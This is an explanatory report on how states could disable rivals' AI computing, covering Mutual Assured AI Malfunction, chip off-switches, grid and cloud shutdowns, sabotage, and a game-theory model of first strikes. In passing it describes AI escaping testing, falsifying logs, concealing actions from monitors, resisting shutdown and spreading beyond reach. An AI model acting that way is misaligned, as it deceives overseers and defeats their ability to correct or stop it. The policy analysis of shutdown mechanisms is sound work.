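# Shared capabilities to disable another state's computing infrastructure: misuse, escalation and verification

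## What it means to be able to switch off a rival's computing

A disabling capability is any means one state has to stop or degrade the computing power that runs another state's artificial intelligence (AI). It might be a cyberattack on a data centre, a missile, an embargo on chips, or a switch that both states have agreed to build into their machines. Since early 2025, writers on AI and national security have debated how such capabilities would affect relations between the United States and China. The capabilities might let each country halt a dangerous AI project in the other, but they might also give each a new way to attack and a new reason to fear attack.

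### Compute and where it sits

People in the field call this processing power "compute". It comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. AI developers need it to train a model, which means fitting its billions of internal numbers to a huge body of data, and to run the finished model for users. The most advanced systems, called frontier AI, need the most compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes clusters of thousands of chips working together in buildings that can cover several football fields and need correspondingly large amounts of power and cooling.

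The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to *AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images and permits. The largest site it lists, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, draws 1,246 megawatts and has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. The 99 sites in the database have a combined power capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Epoch AI estimates that 86 sites held 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026, so a state that wanted to cripple a large part of frontier AI would have relatively few sites to target.

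Most of those targets are in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up there, and about 10% in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that five American companies own over 70% of the world total. Four of the five rent part of their capacity to other firms, so damage to one company's site can halt the work of customers with no connection to the project that alarmed the attacker.

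Outsiders can learn a good deal about a data centre from commercial satellite pictures. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used them to examine a campus in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and inferred that four buildings held 286 megawatts of computing equipment. They could tell that buildings were running from water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured smears where fan blades had moved during the exposure. They estimated that the chips operating inside were equivalent to 81,000 H100s, but this figure was much less certain, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

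Apart from that margin of error, satellite images cannot show which models a data centre is training, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that some sites may be underground or inside other industrial facilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that outsiders will not reliably find the data centres that matter, because a developer could spread its chips over many ordinary sites. It cites an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. The largest projects are easy to find today because developers have had little reason to hide them, but a serious threat of sabotage would give them a reason.

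### Why a rival would want to stop a project

The case for stopping a rival rests on two separate fears about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Ordinary commercial AI would hardly justify attacking another country's industry.

One reason a state might want to be able to switch off a rival's computing is the fear of domination. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons so much faster than anyone else that it might overcome even its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Rivals could not rely on a promise of restraint. In the paper's example, American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia.

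Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that one state could gain such a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of months could become insurmountable if research sped up enough through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement and each generation designs the next. Who is right depends on how steeply progress would accelerate. No government can know that in advance, and a cautious one may act on the worse possibility.

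The other is the fear of a system that nobody controls. During a recursion human oversight would be minimal, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect that even a country's allies would be alarmed, because a runaway system would threaten them too. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, go further. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they regard loss of control, probably ending in human extinction, as the default result of building superintelligence soon.

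A government that fears only domination wants to stop its rival but has no reason to stop itself. One that fears loss of control has grounds to stop every such project, including its own, so it has more reason to accept a switch that works in both directions.

### Latent and agreed capabilities

A latent capability exists without the consent of the state it threatens. It may rest on sabotage, military force or control of suppliers. Control of suppliers can arise from ordinary trade, without hostile preparation, and the power to withhold service remains whatever the supplier's present intentions. Europe's dependence on American technology companies is an example. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, reports that in June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, who is responsible for technology sovereignty at the European Commission, presented measures intended to ensure "nobody has a kill switch"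 over Europe's critical systems. Chavez thinks Washington cannot promise allies that it will never cut off their access to American AI, but can set rules for when it would.

An agreed capability is one that the states concerned have accepted, by treaty or otherwise. The detailed examples for AI are drafts. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, part of a proposed treaty on superintelligence, would have the parties gather AI chips in declared facilities, where the parties could verify that the chips were off and more easily destroy them if a government kept breaking the treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and track AI chips.

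The neatest form of agreed capability would be an off-switch, a mechanism in chips, facilities or licences that stops computing on command or when permission lapses. Treaty parties hold an off-switch jointly when each has placed its own compute under the mechanism and they share the authority to use the switch under rules agreed in advance. Those rules would include a quorum, the number of key-holders who must agree before the switch works. Barnett and Scher use "Off Switch" more broadly, for all the technical, legal and institutional machinery the world would need to halt AI development on demand, of which a device in a chip would be only one component.

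### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the best-known account of latent capabilities. It proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which rivals meet any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres, and the paper arranges these steps in an escalation ladder so that a rival can see what would come next.

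The reasoning has four steps. A state begins a project that could give it dominance. Its rivals learn of the project through espionage. They can damage it, and would rather do so than be dominated. The first state foresees this, expects to lose its investment, and so holds back or negotiates.

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI powers, although elsewhere in the same work they write more cautiously that such a regime "may soon exist". The evidence for the stronger claim mostly shows that AI projects are vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centres are too large and too hot to bury easily, that security at most AI laboratories is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. They add that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare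 to disrupt it.

Deterrence requires both a vulnerable target and leaders who believe that a rival would act. Critics including David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, question whether governments have the foresight to consider such measures. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many American security analysts already understand the stakes and that Chinese analysts presumably do too. That is plausible, but it does not show that either government has changed its plans for fear of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja also distinguish the present "unstructured preemption" from the more stable arrangement they recommend, which would have clearer thresholds and some verification. By their account, the ability and motive to sabotage already exist, but much of the regime has yet to be built.

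Barnett and Scher analyse a similar situation, which they call "Threat of Sabotage", and say that thinking about it is at an early stage. In their view, it stays stable only while states can see one another's projects clearly and can still damage them. Security at the laboratories would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing the technology, yet weak enough to let rival governments look in and interfere. They judge that visibility and the potential for sabotage are probably both high now, when frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change. The dispute remains open, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) refers readers to both the proposal and its critics.

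### Stopping a project and punishing an attack

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first blow. Under MAD, neither side can prevent an attack, but each can retaliate and make an attack suicidal, which strategists call deterrence by punishment. MAIM relies instead on deterrence by denial, in which a rival stops the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja draw this distinction explicitly and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Because MAIM works by denial, they think it matters little whether the victim can identify the saboteur, since the prospect of losing the project is a deterrent regardless of who causes the loss.

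A state that sabotages a project has weaker evidence than one that retaliates, because it acts on a forecast of what the project will become rather than on an attack it knows has happened. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could push states into early or mistaken escalation, but they attribute this danger to the race for superintelligence in general rather than to MAIM.

Denial may also deter less than punishment does. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, and his colleagues object that a state loses its programme whether it halts the work itself or suffers sabotage, so the threat gives a determined government little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that such a government would still have to spend heavily on protection, would have cause to avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, and would reveal its intentions if it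 pressed on. Their response makes a better case for using sabotage to slow a programme than for using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. A state that carries out sabotage also still risks retaliation, since the victim may have missiles of its own.

In the study of deterrence, first-strike advantage is what a state gains by attacking first instead of being attacked first. It would be large if the first attack on a rival's data centres also removed the rival's ability to strike back, and small if both sides could still do equal harm afterwards. Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side gains by striking first in a confrontation, so it falls as first-strike advantage rises. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM could become dangerously unstable if AI projects grew resistant to cyberattack and other covert sabotage, because only the threat of missiles would remain.

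Preventive action aims to stop a rival from growing more powerful in the long term, as when Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981. Pre-emptive action aims to stop an attack that a state believes is imminent. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, though historians dispute how imminent the attack was. Writers on MAIM do not distinguish between the two. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote of "preventive sabotage", while Hendrycks and Khoja later wrote of "preemption", arguing that a rival's sole possession of superintelligence would itself be an imminent threat to a state's existence. The choice of word matters because governments and lawyers have generally been more willing to excuse pre-emption than prevention. Sabotaging a half-built data centre years before it could run a dangerous system is prevention by any ordinary definition.

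A disabling capability, latent or agreed, can go wrong in four ways. First, a state may use it for a surprise attack when there is no dangerous project to stop. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* already warns that data centres may attract adversaries who simply want to harm a rival. Second, a limited shutdown, even a justified one, may cause escalation, with a reply in kind and then a heavier one, until the two states are at war. Third, a faulty sensor or a mistaken intelligence report may act as a false trigger, setting off the capability when no violation has occurred. Fourth, a reckless leader may control the capability, or someone else may capture control of it, for example through an official who acts for a faction or by breaking into a control centre.

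## How computing can be disabled, and how quickly it can be restored

How much harm misuse or error can do depends on the method used to disable computing. A false alarm that pauses a data centre for an afternoon is a nuisance, but one that triggers a missile strike on it may start a war. Methods differ in who controls them, how quickly and selectively they work, how long recovery takes, and whether the victim can tell who acted.

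*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides the means of stopping an AI system into "intervention levels". These run from chips and buildings up to the networks and software through which the system acts. Each level has an "intervention owner", the party with technical control of the switch, who need not be the system's developer. Action at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, an engineer can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and a network operator can block one address or many. Broader action tends to cause more collateral damage.

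The right level depends on the emergency. Blocking an account may be enough to stop a criminal who misuses a commercial model, but an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on its own) that has escaped its developer may call for several broad shutdowns at once. A rival government's training project is harder to stop than either, because it runs on machines the rival controls, has no outside customers to cut off, and has staff who will try to keep it going.

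### Off-switches on the chip

A switch inside the chip would work wherever the chip ended up, even if it were smuggled. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design in which thousands of small circuits called "security blocks" would sit among the circuits that do the computing. Each block would work independently of the others and control a simple operation the chip needs, such as addition or data routing.

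When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero, so the operation it controls does not run. The block generates a nonce, a random number used only once, and the chip's owner sends it to the party that authorises the chip's use. The authoriser signs the nonce with a secret key and sends back the signature, which serves as a licence. The block stores a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. It uses this key to confirm that the licence is genuine and was issued for the current nonce, so an old licence cannot be reused.

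A valid licence adds a fixed amount to the block's allowance, and each operation the block permits subtracts one. The operation stops when the allowance reaches zero. A fault in any part of the chip spoils the overall computation, so the chip is useless until new licences arrive. An owner who wanted to escape control would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the computing circuits beside them, whereas an attacker in ordinary computer security needs only one weakness.

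Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. The blocks could come in several designs, so that one flaw would not unlock the whole chip. One variant uses no cryptography and compares the licence's contents with part of a long stored secret. Petrie calculates that even after this variant had been in use for five years, an attacker would need about a year of guessing to forge a licence.

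Nobody has built these blocks. Petrie reports no prototype or simulation and bases the estimates on circuits that other engineers have published. The blocks would have to go into a future generation of chips, which would take years to design and manufacture and longer to replace the chips already in use. Chip designers would have to cooperate, but Nvidia has publicly rejected kill switches. A flaw in the blocks could also stop legitimate work. An earlier proposal by Petrie would use security hardware already in current chips. It would be quicker to introduce, but it would have a single point of failure that a sophisticated physical attack could target.

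*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives hardware mechanisms of this sort its lowest grade for technological readiness, meaning that not even functional prototypes exist. It gives its highest grade to data-centre controls, including kill switches for the chips and limits on the connections between them. A treaty could therefore start with equipment and inspectors at declared sites, though only in a state that lets them in.

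An embedded switch's effectiveness also depends on who is trying to defeat it. Petrie's main case is a secret private project with a billion dollars that tries to unlock more than 10,000 chips. A treaty between great powers would face a harder case, a government working openly on chips in its own possession. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns that today's commercial mechanisms generally lack defences against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

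### Stopping on command and stopping when permission lapses

An off-switch can halt a chip either when a stop signal arrives or when permission to run stops arriving. In the first design, which is the one people often imagine, the chip runs by default and could halt within seconds of the command, but its owner can defeat the switch by blocking the signal. Petrie rejects this approach because no signal can reliably reach a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. The embedded design uses the second approach, a dead man's switch, like the handle that stops a train if the driver lets go. The chip runs only while it keeps receiving permission, so it halts if the owner cuts communications.

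Chips that need a current licence stop working if the issuer refuses to renew it, but they also stop if the issuer's network fails or an attacker destroys its keys. Petrie's precautions include licences that last for days, backup copies of the keys in several places, and satellite links or couriers to carry licences in an emergency. Requiring a quorum of key-holders would make stolen keys less dangerous.

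The reserve of permission on each chip determines how quickly the switch works and how easily a fault could trigger it. Suppose each chip holds enough for seven days of full-speed work and the issuer tops it up daily. If the issuer breaks down or deliberately refuses to renew permission, a busy chip will keep working for at least six days. That leaves time to repair a breakdown, but it may be too long for a government that has just discovered a dangerous project. A reserve of one hour would make the switch fast, but an hour's network failure could stop every licensed chip in a country.

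Petrie's blocks count operations rather than hours, so an owner who expects no more renewals could run the chips in shifts and spread the remaining computation over a longer period. The allowance also returns to zero whenever a chip restarts. If the issuer refused to renew, a power cut would therefore make the chips unusable at once rather than when the allowance ran out. Even an ordinary blackout would stop the owner's work until the issuer, possibly a rival, sent fresh licences.

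CNAS describes chip licences that expire after a set time or amount of use. An issuer free to refuse renewal for any reason could shut down chips at will, though only after the current licence expired. CNAS says its proposal "does not imply an at-will remote shutdown capability", but this is true only while a licence lasts. CNAS also suggests that creating a licence could require several governments and companies to agree. If all of them had to agree, any one could stop the chips by withholding consent.

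Lapsed permission also leaves the victim unsure what has happened, because a hostile refusal to renew the licence may look the same as a broken link. A signed stop command, by contrast, shows whose key was used, even if a thief used it.

### Shutdown by the companies that run the system

Stopping most AI systems requires no special hardware, because the company operating them can turn them off. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study, sets out six escalating responses to an out-of-control AI in the United States. The first is detection and monitoring. Next, the developer or cloud provider disconnects the system from its network and revokes its credentials. The developer can then shut down the model, and after that the data-centre operator can shut down the facility. If these measures fail, the authorities can try to compel internet carriers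 to cut off the site. Disconnecting the site from the electrical grid comes last because it is the costliest and least precise step.

Each step in stopping an AI can fail. The AI may hold accounts that no human knows about, or copies may already be running on machines outside the developer's control. Isolating a site from the internet means contacting many private companies, and a single missed connection would leave the site online. Colgan and colleagues illustrate these difficulties with the example of a mid-sized firm that licenses an advanced model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems, and gives the firm falsified logs. The original developer cannot stop the agent because it controls neither the adapted version nor the hardware.

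The power to suspend another state's cloud accounts belongs to the country where the cloud company is based. The company can suspend a single foreign customer within minutes and restore the account just as quickly, and the customer will know who did it. This doesn't work against a government that trains models in its own buildings. A training run there could continue even if the internet links were cut, because the chips exchange data inside the building.

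A legal order to cut off some users can disable a service for everyone if the company cannot tell those users apart. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, explains that the company could not verify its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. The order damaged no hardware. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the interruption was temporary.

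### What American proposals would let a government order

Rozenshtein complains that the U.S. government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. Several proposals from 2026 would supply some rules. The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), sponsored by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It was introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9917.

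The bill would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger, after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown, an AI concealing its actions from a monitoring system, a loss of control, and unintended conduct by an AI that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage.

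A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. It could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, the internal numbers that training produces, so that the model could run again if the government lifted the order.

The bill covers systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing, and companies that offer such systems to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from them. Those definitions exclude a secret government project or a young company with little revenue, although the Secretary could revise the definitions by rule. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. It is unclear how this exclusion would apply to a model that breaks out of its testing environment,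 as an OpenAI model did in July 2026, according to Roll Call.

California is at an earlier stage. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), names four advisers and lists an emergency shutoff for frontier models among the proposals under consideration. The governor's order does not yet require one, CBS News reports in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

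A commentary in CyberScoop objects that a mandatory shutdown switch builds a point of failure into technology that banks, power grids and water systems increasingly depend on. The House bill partly addresses this concern by requiring regulators to consider both the risk to critical infrastructure and gentler measures, such as slowing a model down or moving dependent services to a backup. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, still find it "dangerously unclear" who would activate the switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

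### Cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it. Using electricity as a test case, they find that if the United States concluded tomorrow that it had to stop an escaped AI by cutting its power, neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. If private firms would not act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts.

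Even a prompt order might fail. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Cutting a site's grid connection may therefore not shut it down until its generators run out of fuel. Officials would also have to find the right building. Colgan and colleagues are concerned with systems already in use, and because running a model takes far less compute than training it, many smaller and less visible sites could host one. They say a shutdown is unlikely to stop an agent that can move to other machines faster than anyone can detect it and issue an order.

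Some developers are planning their own power plants. NRDC's *The AI Boom Is Stressing the Grid* describes a proposed on-site plant for the Abilene campus of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, that would emit as much greenhouse gas each year as about 2 million cars. Losing the grid would barely affect a site with its own plant. But Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports doubts about the reliability of such sites, and more high-profile failures could leave the industry more dependent on the grid than many companies hope.

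The rules for ordinary grid emergencies are also recent. Fortune's *Over a million people are losing power during a freezing snowstorm* (2026) reports that, until Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued an order early in 2026, it was unclear whether data centres would draw less grid electricity during a storm.

A foreign attacker would not need a court order to cut off electricity, but backup generators would still frustrate the attempt. The attacker would also have to attack the power system, which could black out homes and hospitals, and the victim might not know at first whether the cause was sabotage or a breakdown. Recovery would usually be quick once electricity returned. Loss of power seldom ruins chips, and developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so they would lose only the work since the last copy.

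### Withholding parts and software

An embargo leaves installed chips running, but it gradually reduces computing capacity as components fail, spare parts run out and software goes without security fixes. Even if every machine kept working, the target would fall behind as other countries added more. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, the share held by a country stuck with its present stock would fall by nine-tenths over the same period.

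The target of an embargo normally knows who imposed it, because governments publish their export rules. It is harder to keep chips from the target, because they can be smuggled through other countries. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them to China.

Software gives suppliers a faster way to disable computing. CNAS notes that some firms already offer "operating licenses" under which they can deactivate certain chip features remotely. It adds that expiring licences could also force owners to keep installing security updates. An owner who must accept a supplier's updates to keep operating depends heavily on that supplier's good faith.

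Barnett and colleagues also consider a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. They think an early enough moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, even if nobody controlled the existing chips. Rivals could readily check whether production had stopped, because chip factories are large, costly and fragile. States would ideally agree to the moratorium, but Barnett and colleagues mention that one state might impose it alone as a last resort. After it ended, idle factories would need time to resume production.

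### Sabotage and destruction

Cyber sabotage can slow a training run, corrupt its results, erase data or damage machinery, and recovery depends on which it does. In August 2012 an attack wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, which announced less than two weeks later that it had restored its main internal networks. Stuxnet, a malicious program that came to light in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, and Iran had to replace them. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged it. If the damage looks like an ordinary fault, the victim may not realise for some time that it was attacked.

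Physical destruction can take minutes once a government gives the order, and it is the hardest method to reverse. The owner of a site as large as Colossus 2 in Memphis would have to replace all its chips, and a country under embargo might be unable to buy more. An attack could also kill the people working there. The victim can usually tell where a missile came from, but a bomb or fire set by covert agents might take much longer to trace.

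Barnett and colleagues discuss still blunter methods for stopping a rogue AI that has already spread. They consider it technically fairly simple to shut down an AI confined to data centres once investigators know which machines it is using, but finding those machines could be very difficult or effectively impossible. They are unsure whether anyone could stop an AI that had spread across personal computers. The measures they list for further research include shutting down parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, and using pervasive cyber weapons. None of these could target the rogue system alone, and all would harm people who had nothing to do with it. They also suggest taking steps in advance to slow an AI's spread, for example by having cloud and financial companies check customers' identities more strictly.

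### Which levers can be undone

The times below are rough estimates based on how each method works, because there is no public record of most of these methods being used against a large AI data centre.

| Lever | Who holds it | How fast it acts | How selective it is | Recovery | Can the victim tell who did it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip switch that stops on command | Holders of the command key | Seconds, if the signal arrives | Single chips upwards | Minutes to hours after release | Usually, unless someone stole the key |
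| Permission that lapses | Licence issuer | Hours to days, depending on the reserve | Single chips upwards | Minutes to hours after renewal | Knows the issuer, but may not know whether it refused or failed |
| Cloud or network shutdown | Operator and its home government | Minutes for an account, longer for a whole site | One account upwards | Minutes to hours after access returns | Usually |
| Loss of grid power | Utility or grid operator, or an attacker | At once without backup; otherwise when fuel runs out | A site or a region | Hours to days | Often not at first |
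| Withheld parts and software | Suppliers and their governments | Months to years for parts, sooner for software | A company or a country | Weeks to months after supply resumes | Yes, if the government announces it |
| Cyber sabotage | Intelligence agencies and cyber commands | Minutes to months | One project at best, but may spread | Days to months | Often uncertain |
| Physical destruction | Armed forces or covert agents | Minutes to hours after an order | One building at best | Months to years | Usually for missiles, less often for covert attacks |

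Stop commands, lapsed permissions, operator shutdowns, power cuts and embargoes normally leave the chips, buildings and model weights intact, so they are reversible. Physical destruction can be undone only by rebuilding. Cyber sabotage is reversible if it only interrupts work, but irreversible if it wrecks hardware or erases weights that nobody has copied.

The embedded off-switch could stop chips permanently if an attacker destroyed every copy of its secret keys. Petrie's main design fixes the matching public keys in the chip's circuitry, so the owner could not substitute new ones. Without the backups that Petrie recommends, a raid on a few vaults could disable as much compute as strikes on many data centres.

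Restarting the machines does not recover the time lost. If a lead of months can be decisive, as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, a shutdown could decide who wins even if it damages no chips. The victim also does not always control when a reversible shutdown ends. It can repair a power line or rebuild erased software itself, but it cannot sign its own licences, and it would need years to make the advanced chips that a supplier withholds.

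## When the ability to disable tempts a state to act first

A government might disable a rival's compute because it fears a particular AI project, is about to start a conventional war, or expects the rival to strike. The attack could look the same from outside in each case, but the remedies differ. Cancelling the project would satisfy a government that feared it, but would not restrain one that was planning an invasion.

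### Three motives for a first strike

Under MAIM, a state attacks because it fears another state's AI project. It aims to stop whatever trains or runs a particular system, so it has no reason to strike if the project halts or turns out to be harmless.

A state opening a conventional war has a broader target. Whatever it believes about superintelligence, it wants to slow the enemy's armed forces and disrupt the economy that supplies them. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 brought the first real attacks on data centres. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* describes how Iranian drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March, causing fires and power cuts. A drone that struck nearby may have caused the damage to a third site, in Bahrain. The Intercept (2026) calls the Iranian strikes the first deliberate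 attack on private data centres in military history. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March.

These attacks show that armies now treat data centres as targets, but they came after the fighting had begun. Nobody has yet opened a war by attacking data centres. It would not be hard to do, since owners protect these buildings against intruders but not against drones and missiles, as Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) points out.

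An attacker that is ready to invade may need only a short outage. An off-switch that stopped a country's chips for two days would not permanently damage them, but it might give the attacker enough time to land an army. Quick recovery therefore protects less against a planned war than against a mistaken shutdown in peacetime.

The third motive can arise even between governments that both prefer peace. Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist, called it the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

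### How fear can feed on itself

In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström modelled Schelling's idea as a mathematical game. Each side knows how costly it would find an arms build-up but can only guess at the other side's cost. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the same fear could work between two states that can disable each other's compute.

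Both states must decide at the same moment whether to strike or wait. Striking costs a state *c*, which covers lost trade, diplomatic damage and the risk of retaliation. Waiting costs nothing if the rival also waits, but costs *L* if the rival strikes. Let *p* be the probability of a strike by the rival, as the state sees it. The average cost of waiting is then *pL*, and striking is cheaper whenever

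*p* > *c*/*L*.

For example, a government that would lose 20 by striking first and 100 by being struck first will strike once it thinks the chance of an attack is above 20%.

Neither government knows the other's *c*. Suppose that each *c* is equally likely to fall anywhere from −5 to 95. A negative value describes a government that would gain by striking even a harmless rival, and 5% of possible governments are of this sort. A government strikes if its *c* is below *pL*, and the fraction of the range below *pL* is (*pL* + 5)/100. If each side judges the other correctly, this fraction must equal *p* itself:

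*p* = 0.05 + (*L*/100)*p*.

When *L* is 100, the equation becomes *p* = 0.05 + *p*, which has no solution below 1. Each government knows at the start that there is a 5% chance the other is aggressive, so it strikes if its own cost is below 5. This raises the chance of a strike to 10%. Governments with costs below 10 then strike too, which raises the chance to 15%, and the process continues until both sides are certain to strike, even though 95% of the possible governments would have preferred to leave a peaceful rival alone.

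When *L* is 50, the equation is *p* = 0.05 + 0.5*p*, so *p* = 0.10. Fear still spreads, but each round adds half as much as the one before. Each state's chance rises from 5% to 7.5%, then to 8.75%, and settles at 10%. The table gives the result for other values of *L*.

| Loss from suffering the first strike (*L*) | Chance that each state strikes | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 10% |
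| 25 | 7% | 13% |
| 50 | 10% | 19% |
| 75 | 20% | 36% |
| 90 | 50% | 75% |
| 95 or more | 100% | 100% |

The danger rises slowly at first and then very fast, so a country that could lose nearly everything in one attack would gain a great deal from even a modest reduction in its exposure, *L*. It could reduce *L* by agreeing to use only methods the victim can reverse, or by keeping reserve compute that would survive an attack.

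When one state has reserves, both are less likely to strike. If one state would lose 100 and the other only 25, the more exposed state strikes with a probability of about 13% and the other with about 8%. The exposed state is less afraid because it knows that its rival has little reason to panic.

Reversibility is a less certain benefit than surviving reserves because, unlike them, it may also make a state more willing to strike first. A government that would never bomb a data centre might suspend the centre's licences for a week. Suppose that reversible methods lowered every *c* by 10, so that the range ran from −15 to 85, and also cut *L* from 50 to 25. The chance that each state strikes would double, from 10% to 20%. Reversible methods make a first strike less likely only if they reduce the victim's loss, *L*, by enough to outweigh the reduction in *c*.

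The game also assumes that a state escapes the whole loss by striking first. If the rival kept enough disabling capability to hit back, striking first might avert only half the loss. A state would then strike only when *p* exceeded 2*c*/*L*, which has the same effect as halving *L*. The incentive to strike first therefore depends on whether a state's means of attack would survive, as well as whether its chips would.

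The percentages depend on the invented range of costs, so they are not predictions about the United States and China. Each state in the game moves once, without communicating, while real governments can wait, watch and talk. Baliga and Sjöström found that if aggressive governments are rare enough, exchanging messages can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero, even where one would be certain without communication. The game also assumes that each government acts as a single rational decision-maker and never misreads a warning.

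### When waiting looks more dangerous

A government may strike without expecting any attack, because it fears that it will soon lose the power to act. Suppose it sees a 40% chance that a rival's project will lead to domination, which it counts as a loss of 100, and it counts sabotaging the project as a loss of 30. If it were sure that it could act later with the same loss, it should wait. It would probably learn that the project was harmless, and its expected loss would be only 12 (40% of 30). If this were its last chance to act, waiting would bring an expected loss of 40, which is worse than the loss of 30 from immediate sabotage.

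Between these extremes, the decision depends on the chance that sabotage will still be possible later. With these numbers, the government strikes now if it puts that chance below about 36%. A project that will stay visible and vulnerable is therefore safer from an early attack than one that will soon be hidden and fortified.

A state's lead in AI might also end its rival's chance to attack. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates the objections to MAIM that he and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller made earlier. One is that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could block any later attack, making its rival's threats ineffective. A rival that foresaw this would have to attack before that point or give up the option.

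American companies publicly discuss the prospect of a lasting lead. Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China if they act against evasion of export controls and the copying of American models. The company expects such a lead to help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety. A strategist in Beijing could just as easily read the argument as a warning about how much time China has left to act.

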